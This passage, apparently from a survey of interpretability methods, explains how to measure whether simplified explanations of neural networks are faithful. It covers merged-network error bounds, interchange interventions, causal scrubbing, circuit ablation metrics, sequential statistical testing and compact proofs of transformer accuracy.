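Approximate merging doesn't always have a coarsest solution, because closeness, unlike equality, isn't transitive. If we add a third hidden unit with incoming weight 1.2 to the small network, then with δ = 0.2 we can merge the units with weights 0.8 and 1.0, or those with weights 1.0 and 1.2. Either merge leaves two units, but we can't do both, because 0.8 and 1.2 are 0.4 apart. Two people could therefore produce different explanations of the same size from the same network, and neither could merge theirs further.

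The tolerance on weights is also a poor guide to the output error. The three-unit network outputs 3x. Merging two units changes the output to either 2.8x or 3.2x, depending on which weight the merged unit takes. If we ignore the rule and merge all three with weight 1.0, the output is still 3x because the errors of the first and third units cancel.

Chau and colleagues use a more flexible method that can replace a unit with a combination of other units. In the running example, h1 is always 0.8 times h2, so deleting h1 and giving h2 an outgoing weight of 1.8 causes no error. On networks with 400 or more neurons, their method removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. Prabhakar's merging, which they were the first to implement, removed 55%.

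Their error bound also avoids the doubling and doesn't need the slope of the whole network. For our usual explanation, in which h2 replaces h1 unchanged, the bound is about 1.4 (if we measure a weight matrix by its largest column sum). But it holds only for inputs on which someone has bounded the error of each replacement. If these are just a list of test images, it is simpler to run both networks on them and compare the outputs. To cover new inputs, one has to prove bounds on the replacement errors for a whole region of inputs.

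In the experiments, the real errors were far smaller than the worst-case bounds. One method for repairing reduced networks tried restoring each removed neuron and kept the most helpful one. It mostly chose neurons in the first layer, which fits with errors growing through the layers, since an error in the first layer passes through all the others.

### Computing the error with a combined network

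Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, build a third network whose output is the error, instead of adding up worst cases from a formula. They put the original and the reduced network side by side, feed both the same input, and add a last layer that subtracts one output from the other. If one network has fewer layers, they pad it with layers that pass their values on unchanged.

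They then use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every output the combined network can produce for a given range of inputs. The largest absolute value in this set bounds the error. In our example the combined network outputs 1.8x − 2x = −0.2x, so an exact analysis gives a worst-case error of 0.2.

They first reduced a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons to one with two hidden layers of 10, and the error bound was 26.1227. All the outputs they plotted were within this distance of the smaller network's outputs.

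Their more practical test used ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They reduced 27 networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons to two layers of 10 and checked one safety property with the safety-margin rule. The small networks were enough to prove 18 of the originals safe. The results for the other nine were inconclusive, and checking the full networks showed six were safe and three unsafe.

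The rule succeeded for every safe network with an error bound of 0.0254 or less and failed for every safe network with a bound of 0.0369 or more. The three unsafe networks all had bounds below 0.007, but even a better explanation could not have proved them safe.

Checking all 27 original networks took about 2,240 seconds, while checking the small ones took 13, a saving that Xiang and Shao describe as significant. The real saving is about a fifth, because the nine uncertain cases accounted for about 80% of the original time and still have to be checked in full. The listed times also seem to leave out the time needed to compute the error bounds, which requires analysing each original network as part of a combined one. The method is therefore most useful when one error bound can be reused for many safety questions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) uses the same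 construction for networks that control machines.

Xiang and Shao compare only the outputs. Prabhakar's bound is looser, but it covers every merged unit in every layer, so it applies to the explanation's internal computation as well as its outputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a similar construction to check circuits. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, hold everything outside the circuit at fixed values, and use a verification program to determine whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ for any input in a chosen region. In a second test, they let those values be any that the network produces on inputs in the region. This covers a continuous range of interventions, whereas most studies test only a sample. In their experiments on vision models, circuits found by sampling could become unfaithful after even tiny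 changes to the input.

Removing components from a circuit one at a time can stop too early. In a toy example, three components together compute the right answer, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But two of the three cancel each other out, so removing both at once leaves a single component that computes the right answer on its own.

### Tracking the difference directly

Reachability analysis can also give loose bounds. A version that takes little compute stores only a range for each value. In the running example, the network's output lies between 0 and 1.8 and the explanation's between 0 and 2. If we ignore that both depend on the same x, the difference could be anything from −2 to 1.8, so the error bound is 2.

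We can get a much tighter bound by tracking the difference from the start. The value of h1 differs from H by between −0.2 and 0, and h2 equals H. Adding these differences gives an output difference between −0.2 and 0. The bound is now exactly 0.2, even though we still store only ranges.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, write the change at each layer, before the activation function, as

new difference = (W − W′) · x + W′ · (old difference) + difference in biases

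where W and W′ are the weights of the original and the reduced network, and x is what the original network feeds into the layer. As with Markov chains, part of the error is new and part is carried forward. When the two networks are similar, W − W′ is small, so much of what they compute cancels. An analysis that treats them as unrelated loses this cancellation and builds up a worst case at every layer.

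*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses more precise shapes called zonotopes, which record how several values depend on the same unknowns. It tracks one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, which starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows the advantage by comparing a network with a copy of itself. Tracking the difference gives exactly zero, while tracking the two networks separately accumulates error and fails to prove that they are the same.

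SimCert can also bound the error for all but a small fraction of the inputs in a region, instead of for every input. The calculation assumes that the varying inputs are independent. On an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, some of them removed, allowing 0.01% of inputs to exceed the error threshold made the certified region only 9% to 20% wider than the worst-case method's.

Depth had a larger effect. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the method could certify pixel changes of up to 0.032 with three layers and 0.017 with four, at the same 99.99% level. The extra layer nearly halved the limit, but two networks are too few to show how it changes with more depth.

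None of these methods uses an understanding of what the network's parts do, which is another possible source of tighter proofs.

### When errors fade, add up or multiply

All of these bounds depend on how much a layer enlarges the error it receives. Suppose each layer multiplies the old error by g and adds a new error of 0.01:

| Growth factor g | After 10 layers | After 50 layers | After 100 layers |
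|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When g is below 1, the total error levels off, as it did for the Markov chain that forgets. When g equals 1, it grows steadily, and when g is above 1, the earliest errors eventually make up most of it. The three cases are hard to tell apart after ten layers, so a test on a shallow network or a short run may not show which one applies.

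In Prabhakar's bound, g is 2a, so the bound levels off only if the number of units times the largest weight is below one half. Very few useful networks meet this condition, but errors may still fade in many that don't, because the bound assumes that every error is multiplied by the largest weight.

The same layer can also remove one error and leave another unchanged. If we add a layer that caps the small network's output at 1, the worst error falls from 0.2 to 0.1. At x = 1, both the network and the explanation reach the cap, so the error disappears. At x = 0.5, they output 0.9 and 1.0, so the error of 0.1 remains. A layer that multiplies by ten would enlarge both errors. Anyone who reports a small error at an early layer should therefore also report what the later layers do to it.

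### Replacing several layers of a language model

In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own result. An error in the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. *LACE-SVD* (2026), which compresses language models, points out that such an error changes the input of every later layer, so the damage compounds.

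*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors from several layers combine. It used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations with a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It replaced the activations at four layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B with these approximations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. It then compared this with the sum of the declines from replacing each layer on its own.

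With ordinary autoencoders, the joint loss was much smaller than the sum of the single-layer losses, especially when the autoencoders used few directions. If errors amplified each other, we would expect the joint loss to be larger than the sum. One likely reason it was smaller is that the layers carry much of the same information, so a later replacement can't lose what an earlier one has already lost. Poduval and colleagues measured text prediction, so their result doesn't show that differences in the activations shrink. Single-layer tests still predicted the joint effect poorly, since adding up their losses would have overestimated it.

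They also trained a new kind of autoencoder that represents only the part of a layer's activations that an earlier layer doesn't predict. It reproduced 78–86% of the variation in the activations, compared with 82–90% for the ordinary kind. But the model predicted text better with the new kind when every replacement started from clean activations. When later replacements started from activations that earlier ones had changed, the new kind was better only if it could use 160 or more directions.

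*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar mismatch after replacing layers of the model Gemma 3 4B with a small selection of their own neurons plus a trained linear correction. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, a common type of learned replacement, even though the layer's activations were much further off. Adding more terms brought the activations closer but didn't improve the predictions. A bound based on the total size of the error therefore includes some errors that evidently have little effect on later layers.

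People can also stop errors from growing by correcting them at every layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacement models with "error nodes", which add back whatever the explanation missed. The replacement then matches the original model exactly on the prompt used to compute the corrections. But nobody has explained what the corrections contain, and in circuits built from sparse autoencoders, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the explained part would stay close to the model without the corrections.

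## Estimating faithfulness by sampled interventions

For most large networks, nobody can compute a useful worst-case bound. Researchers instead run a sample of interventions and count how often the explanation predicts what the network does. This works on any network they can run and modify, but the result is only an estimate and depends on which interventions they sample.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

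A single test with an interchange intervention has five steps:

1. Draw two inputs, a base and a donor. (Many papers call the donor the "source".)
2. Run the network on the donor and record the internal value that corresponds to one of the explanation's variables.
3. Run the network on the base, overwrite that internal value with the recorded one, and note the output.
4. Make the same swap in the explanation and note its output.
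5. Score the test 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the mean score over many such tests:

accuracy = tests with matching outputs / all tests

If the base and the donor are always the same input, the swaps change nothing. Geiger and colleagues point out that the accuracy is then just the share of inputs on which the network and the explanation give the same output.

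*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example small enough to run every test. A network computes "p and q" from inputs that are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q and h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs "true" if their sum is greater than 1. In the explanation, h1 stands for p and h2 for q.

The network's output is correct on all four inputs. But suppose the base has only q true and the donor has only p true. When we copy p from the donor, both inputs are true in the explanation, so it outputs "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 and h2 stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the output is "false".

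Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs, and either of two variables can be swapped, so there are 32 tests. The network's output matches the explanation's in 26 of them, an accuracy of 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network to give the explanation's answer after a swap. One update raised the accuracy to 100% and left the network's answers without a swap unchanged.

The original 81% is weak evidence of faithfulness because "p and q" is usually false. The explanation predicts "true" in eight of the 32 tests, and the network agrees in only two of those. A useless explanation that always answers "false" would match the network in 30 tests, or 94%. Accuracy should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the score of the best constant answer. Li and colleagues add that a single overall accuracy doesn't show where in the input space the explanation fails.

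### Swaps that should change nothing

Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In one of the post's examples, the input is a list of three numbers. According to the explanation, part A of the network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, a later part combines the two results with "or", and nothing else affects the output.

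If this is right, then on the input (5, 6, 7) we can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. We can replace the activations of parts the explanation leaves out with those from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements in the same run, drawing new random inputs as it goes. The result is the network's average performance after scrubbing, which should be close to its normal performance.

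Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim than "A represents this variable". It tests only whether the explanation groups inputs correctly, and some wrong explanations do that too. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) gives an example in which the network computes 1/x at some step but the explanation has x there, with x always positive. Two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so every permitted swap leaves the network unchanged, and the paper concludes that causal scrubbing rates this explanation as perfect.

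The same thing happens in the running example. H is different for every x between 0 and 1, so the only permitted donor for an input is that input. The explanation Y = 2H therefore passes perfectly, even though it is off by up to 0.2.

### Switching off everything outside the circuit

The usual circuit test, mentioned earlier, disables (or "ablates") everything outside the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula

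faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

where each term is the average performance under that condition. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model.

This shows what the circuit can do, but the intact model may not depend on it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also measures the damage from removing the circuit, and points out that other components may compensate for the loss. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, compares this damage with the effect of cutting the same number of random connections. When the model had to work out which of two people receives an object, cutting the circuit's connections lowered accuracy to 0.52, while the random cuts left it at 0.98. However, only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut one at a time.

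Ablation requires a replacement value. The simplest is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that this choice is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. Another option is the component's average activation. Redwood Research prefer its activation on a random other input, because this keeps the activation's usual range of values and removes only its connection to the current input.

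The choice of replacement value can greatly change the score. In the small network, suppose the proposed circuit is h2 alone, and its score is its output as a percentage of the network's. With h1 set to zero, the circuit outputs x instead of 1.8x and scores 56% on every input. With h1 set to its average, 0.4, the circuit outputs x + 0.4, which is 78% of the network's output at x = 1 and 144% at x = 0.25. If we average the outputs before taking the percentage, both averages are 0.9 and the circuit scores 100%, although its output on individual inputs is off by up to 0.4 in either direction.

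The score for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, which works out who receives an object, also depends on the ablation method. Its discoverers reported 87%, but other reasonable methods could push the score below 0%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also found that calculating the percentage for each prompt before averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The paper also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

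The paper also examines tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. In one, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", a connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is ablated by setting it to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if its value is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing. In an earlier study, three automatic search methods seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because the study defined that circuit using zeros but searched for it using copied values. When the same kind of ablation was used for both, all three methods found exactly the correct circuit.

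The right circuit therefore depends on the question being asked. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 output a name. Mean ablation leaves that mechanism in place and isolates the one that determines which of the two names GPT-2 outputs.

Researchers have not settled on one method since that paper appeared in 2024. *Circuit Condensation* copies activations from altered prompts. With averages instead, two of its circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00, while a third, in another model, still scored 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses averages and reports that satisfying even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) says that papers often do not explicitly state the replacement value, the metric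 and the reference distribution.

Researchers should at least report these choices. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds three checks for anyone who ablates a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). They should verify what their code actually sets to zero, use a metric that isn't already at its floor or ceiling, and compare the effect with that of ablating matched heads, on data they didn't use to select the head.

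### How many tests are enough

After choosing a test, an evaluator needs to know how far the score from a sample could be from the true average. Asiaee treats this as an ordinary problem in statistics. The evaluator first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, then uses the sample to estimate the average score over those two distributions.

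If the evaluator fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the probability of missing the true value. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69.

| Margin of error | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 185 |
| ±0.05 | 738 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 |
| ±0.001 | 1,844,440 |

The number of tests the formula requires doesn't depend on the size of the network. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tests. The tests must be independent, so the formula doesn't apply when the same few prompts are paired repeatedly.

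Searching for the best result also requires more tests. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so someone who tests them all and reports the best one has 144 chances to be misled by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by 144, which raises the number of tests needed for a margin of 0.01 to about 43,300 per head.

### Watching the results arrive

Few people fix the number of tests in advance. They check the score after 100 tests, then after 500, and may stop when it looks good. The formula isn't valid if they do this, because each check is another chance to stop on a score that is good only by luck.

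Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after each test. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the allowed probability of error among all possible stopping points, with less for later ones. With that version, the margin after 18,445 tests is 0.025 instead of 0.01, and reaching 0.01 takes about 139,000 tests.

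A second version, based on betting, is much cheaper. Imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the true agreement rate is m. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ · (score − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the test. If the true rate is m, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting amount is at most 5%. So the evaluator can reject every m against which the gambler has multiplied the money by 20.

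Suppose every test agrees and the claim is m = 0.90. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, λ = 0.5, the money grows by 5% per test and passes 20 times the starting amount after 62 tests. Asiaee's procedure has to learn how much to bet, and it needed 64 tests to certify at least 90% agreement for an explanation identical to the network, compared with 889 for the simpler version.

In Asiaee's experiments, betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30. The reduction comes from scores that vary little, so it should be smaller for explanations that often fail. Asiaee also simulated an evaluator who checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

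### Looking for failures without distorting the score

Evaluators who find a failure naturally want to try more tests like it, but the extra tests make the explanation look worse than it is on the declared distribution. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by its probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the distribution actually sampled.

Suppose an explanation fails on one kind of swap, which makes up 1% of the declared distribution. The evaluator draws 70% of tests from that distribution and uses only this kind of swap for the other 30%. Failures then make up 30.7% of the results. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, which brings the estimated failure rate back to 1%. Drawing some tests from the declared distribution prevents any weight from becoming very large.

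The correction keeps the estimate valid, but in these experiments a search that learned from earlier failures needed more tests than random sampling. To show that a poor explanation's accuracy was below 70%, the search took a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for random sampling. To certify that a better explanation was at least 90% accurate, it took 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217. The poor explanation failed almost half the time, so random sampling found its failures easily. A targeted search should help more when failures are rare.

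### Mild swaps and severe swaps

Asiaee tested these methods on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The network's second hidden layer has 512 units, and the simplified versions below keep 256 of them. In each test, every retained unit takes its value from a donor image with probability p, and the digits output by the original and simplified networks are compared.

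| How the network was simplified | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | Accuracy at p = 0.1 | Tests to certify 90% at p = 0.1 (Hoeffding / betting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 / 64 |
| Merge units with learned maps | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 / 93 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 / 249 |

All three can be certified as at least 90% accurate at p = 0.1, but none comes close at p = 0.5. The networks and their simplified versions are the same in both columns, so the difference is due entirely to how severe the swaps are.

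Mild swaps can make the test too easy. At p = 0.1, about 26 of the 256 retained units change, and both networks may still recognise the base image. The test then differs little from comparing outputs on ordinary images. At p = 0.5, half the units come from each image, which may create a hidden state that no real image produces. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several levels of severity. Reporting how often the swaps changed the original network's answer would also help, since a test in which the answer never changes provides little evidence about the mechanism.

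Higher severity also made the choice of score matter more. In a separate comparison, three scores gave similar results for p up to 0.2. At p = 0.5, the explanation's accuracy was 0.674 under the right-or-wrong score and 0.578 under a score based on the output probabilities, and their intervals didn't overlap.

### The indirect-object circuit again

Asiaee also tested circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, using a recovery score. The evaluator runs the model on an altered prompt but restores the circuit's activations from the original prompt. The score is the share of the lost performance that this recovers, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

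Circuits of 3 to 13 heads all recovered between 96% and 97%. With betting, certifying that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% took 102 tests, and certifying 95% took 357. With Hoeffding intervals, the first claim took 1,875 tests, and the second couldn't be certified within the limit of 2,000.

The three-head circuit recovered 96.4% and the 13-head circuit 97.2%. Restoring a late head's activation also restores what earlier heads contributed to it, so a few late heads can score well without the components they depend on. The three-head score therefore doesn't show that those heads alone produce nearly all of the behavior. Because the scores are capped, a prompt on which the circuit overshoots also counts as a perfect match.

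Asiaee states explicitly that the intervals describe how well a sample estimates a chosen score, but can't show that the score measures the right thing or that the explanation gives the right causal structure.

### Testing the scores on known systems

One way to check whether a score measures the right thing is to apply it to explanations known to be true or false. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* did this with its ten simulated systems, and also built six small cases in which a false explanation is especially hard to detect. Some of these cases appeared earlier, in the discussion of which error measure to choose. The table shows whether interchange intervention accuracy could distinguish the true explanation from the false one.

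| What is wrong with the explanation | Detected? |
|---|---|
| It leaves out a resource that affects the number of prey | No |
| It leaves out a backup path to the output | No |
| It gets an intermediate value wrong and compensates later | No |
| It says x affects y through m, but x affects m and y separately | Yes |
| It has the wrong rule for a state that no input produces | Yes |
| It says x affects m and y separately, but x affects y through m | No |

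Scores that only compare outputs, input sensitivities or the information in internal states did no better, and none was consistently reliable across the six cases. The paper's own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six, but it detected the first two only with noise also added to the omitted parts.

Interchange accuracy never disturbs the omitted parts, which is also why it failed there. The third failure is the earlier case in which the system computes m = 2x and the explanation has m = 3x. Setting m by hand exposes the mistake, but copying its value from one input to another doesn't. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that interchange accuracy uses only the explanation's output, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

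Whether the third explanation is false depends on the state map τ. If τ multiplies the system's m by 1.5, the explanation is an exact abstraction. The study fixed τ so that m means the same thing in the system and the explanation, which makes "m = 3x" false. Interchange accuracy usually doesn't fix how internal values are translated, so a perfect score can at best confirm the explanation up to a relabelling of its variables. That may be enough to predict answers, but not to read m off the network and use it as a number.

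The last row is puzzling because the swap described at the start of this section would expose the explanation's error. The system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation gives y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. If the base is x = 0 and the donor is x = 1, copying m from the donor gives an output of 5 in the system and 2 in the explanation. The study's version of the score presumably left out this kind of swap. The fifth row also depends on the version of the score, because copying values from real inputs can never produce a state that no input produces.

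The results therefore support testing the omitted parts more clearly than they support a ranking of scores. The researchers designed both the winning measure and the cases, and only two of the ten larger systems had omitted parts to disturb. A false explanation also counted as "detected" if its scores differed significantly from those of a true one over 100 runs, but someone explaining a real network has only one explanation and no true version to compare it with.

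Perfect interchange accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. It leaves open whether the omitted parts matter, whether the internal values are right, and what happens in states that the swaps never reached. Sutter and colleagues found that even a network with random weights can score highly if the state map is flexible enough. And unless someone has run every possible swap, the sample may have missed a failure.

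How many tests it takes to find an error depends mostly on how often the error appears. In most of the simulated systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a false explanation. An experiment on rarer errors used compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence, and tested an explanation that is wrong only when the first token is the smallest. This happens in one of every ℓ sequences of length ℓ, and detecting it with 95% reliability took about 2.5ℓ tests, regardless of the transformer's size. If an explanation fails on one input in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

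## Proving an error bound for a trained network

Unlike random tests, a proof can rule out errors that are too rare to appear in a sample, because it covers every input in a chosen range. The layer-by-layer bounds for merged networks are proofs, but they use only the weights and no understanding of what the parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an understanding makes a proof shorter.

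### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible lists. Each model has a single attention head, which scores each number in the list, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the numbers according to those weights. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies the number it attends to most. The whole explanation is that the model attends to the largest number and copies it.

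Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and an argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

A program that always returns zero gives a valid but useless lower bound on the network's accuracy. A program can also find the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million lists. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion operations. For lists of twenty numbers, it would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

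Grouping the lists makes the proof shorter. Take the list (12, 7, 40, 25), where the last number must be treated separately because the model gives its answer at that position. Gross and colleagues prove that the model gets this list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. These keep 40 as the largest number and 25 as the last, and they use at most one other number from the original, as in (12, 12, 40, 25) or (7, 40, 7, 25). The head's output is a weighted mixture, so if neither 12 nor 7 alone can change the answer from 40, the two together can't either. Assuming the worst order for each simpler list leaves fewer than 200,000 cases to check.

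Replacing parts of the model with something easier to compute makes the proofs even shorter. A number four below the largest gets about 1/140 as much attention as the largest, so its exact value hardly matters. The program can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the most harmful of them.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
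| Group the lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The proved accuracy falls because the program counts the model's answer for a list as wrong whenever it can't prove that the answer is right. The last two proofs save no operations at this size. They shorten the part about attention, but Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the part about copying.

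The result also depends on how the program combines worst cases. Suppose the output is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number. The first term is either 0 or 10, and the second is always minus the first, so the sum is always 0. If the program minimizes each term separately, it gets 0 and −10, so its lower bound on the sum is −10. The sum can't actually be that low, because the shared number would need a different value in each term. The program avoids most of this underestimate by first moving the average effect of the shared number from one term to the other. Without that step, the third proof in the table certifies 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

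The proof that groups the lists also works for longer lists. It certified 94.1% accuracy for models that take five numbers as input, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes.

### Grading an explanation by its proof

A proof of this kind resembles an ablation in which the parts outside the explanation take the worst possible values, so the result, unlike a circuit score, doesn't depend on which replacement values the evaluator chooses.

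*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations from any method. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. A single-state model that explains nothing would give a useless bound, and an explanation that lists the answer to every input would need a very long proof.

Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the bound is tighter when the simplified explanation is more faithful. Their shorter proofs reduce the attention scores to one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. This pattern was on average about 620 times stronger than the next strongest one, but the ratio varied between models. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter when the ratio was larger. In the type of proof where this trend was clearest, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation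 in the bound.

A loose bound can mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a good proof. Even a tight bound does not show that the explanation is the only correct one, because it certifies only the network's accuracy.

### Structureless noise

Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. It reaches 0.5 less than once in a million cases. But a proof has to allow for all hundred effects having the same direction, which gives a total of 1.

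Gross and colleagues call this problem structureless noise, and they measured it in one of their models. The model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After they removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the four remainders looked random. They multiplied these remainders together and found that the noise changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. This is harmless because raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale.

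Multiplying the remainders out takes too much computation for a short proof, so the proof has to bound their product with less. The best of these bounds was 5.67. A method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights gave 97, which is the difference in score between numbers about 14 apart. With that bound, the proof can't rule out that the model attends to 30 when the largest number is 40. The crudest method multiplies the overall sizes of the four remainders and gave 2,732, about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

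The bounds are loose because they allow the largest errors in each matrix to line up with the largest errors in the next. In another comparison on this model, switching to the method that gave 97 lowered the proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, made in reply to the objection that proofs won't scale, that the difficulties in proving things about networks are difficulties in understanding them. If the noise has no structure, there may be nothing left to understand, and the short proof will still give a loose bound.

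### Axioms for the parts and for their composition

A compact proof certifies how accurate the whole network is, but it doesn't require each step of the explanation to match a step of the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* sets out a requirement that the steps match, based on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs by running them on simplified values (such as "positive" instead of 7).

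The analyst splits the network and the explanation into the same number of components. After each component, the state map τ translates activations into the explanation's values, and a second map, γ, translates those values back into activations. An explanation is ε-accurate if it satisfies four axioms, each of which may fail on at most a share ε of inputs:

- Prefix equivalence: running the first i components of the network and translating the result gives the same value as running the first i components of the explanation.
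- Component equivalence: the explanation's component i, given the network's actual state in translated form, correctly predicts the network's next state.
- Prefix replaceability: if the explanation's first i components replace the network's, and γ translates their result back into activations, the network's final output stays the same.
- Component replaceability: the final output also stays the same if the explanation replaces component i alone.

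An explanation can do well on every component and still fail as a whole. If each component fails on a share ε of inputs, the paper can prove only that the first i components together fail on at most a share iε. With 20 components and ε = 5%, this bound allows failure on every input. For replaceability, the paper has a bound only under the assumptions that every component of the network is reversible and that γ exactly undoes τ. This is why the axioms test the components both separately and in sequence.

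The paper checks the axioms on a sample of inputs and reports the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for ε. A low ε is therefore a statistical result and doesn't prove anything about the worst case.

The main case study is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 possible assignments of true and false to the variables. The network is right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the explanation, the first layer reads the clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula on particular assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active.

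The researchers described these neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on its list. The detailed description uses small decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Error (ε) | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
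| Final output after replacing everything up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description is worse at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the output, so someone who tested only outputs would prefer it. The low output errors also depend on γ, which sets active neurons to 2 even though τ translates any activation of 0.5 or more as active. Without this boost, the output errors rise to 13.5% for the simple description and 24.9% for the decision trees.

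The size of ε also depends on which values count as equal. The explanation of the first layer identified every clause correctly on 80,000 test formulas when "A or B" and "B or A" counted as equal. When the order also had to match, ε was 85%.

The second case study tests an older explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In this explanation, the network represents the numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. The explanation passed on every test input when the researchers treated two intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the values from the second component to one decimal place, ε for that component was 1, the worst possible result. The paper acknowledges that the looser definition of equality provides weaker validation of the network's internal behaviour.

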